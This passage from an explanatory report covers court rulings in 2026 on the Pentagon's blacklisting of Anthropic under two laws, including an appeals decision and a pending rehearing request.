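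Hegseth had used two separate laws, and courts have ruled differently on them. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One of the three judges dissented.

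Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Neither ruling depended on whether Claude could identify a target reliably enough for an autonomous weapon.
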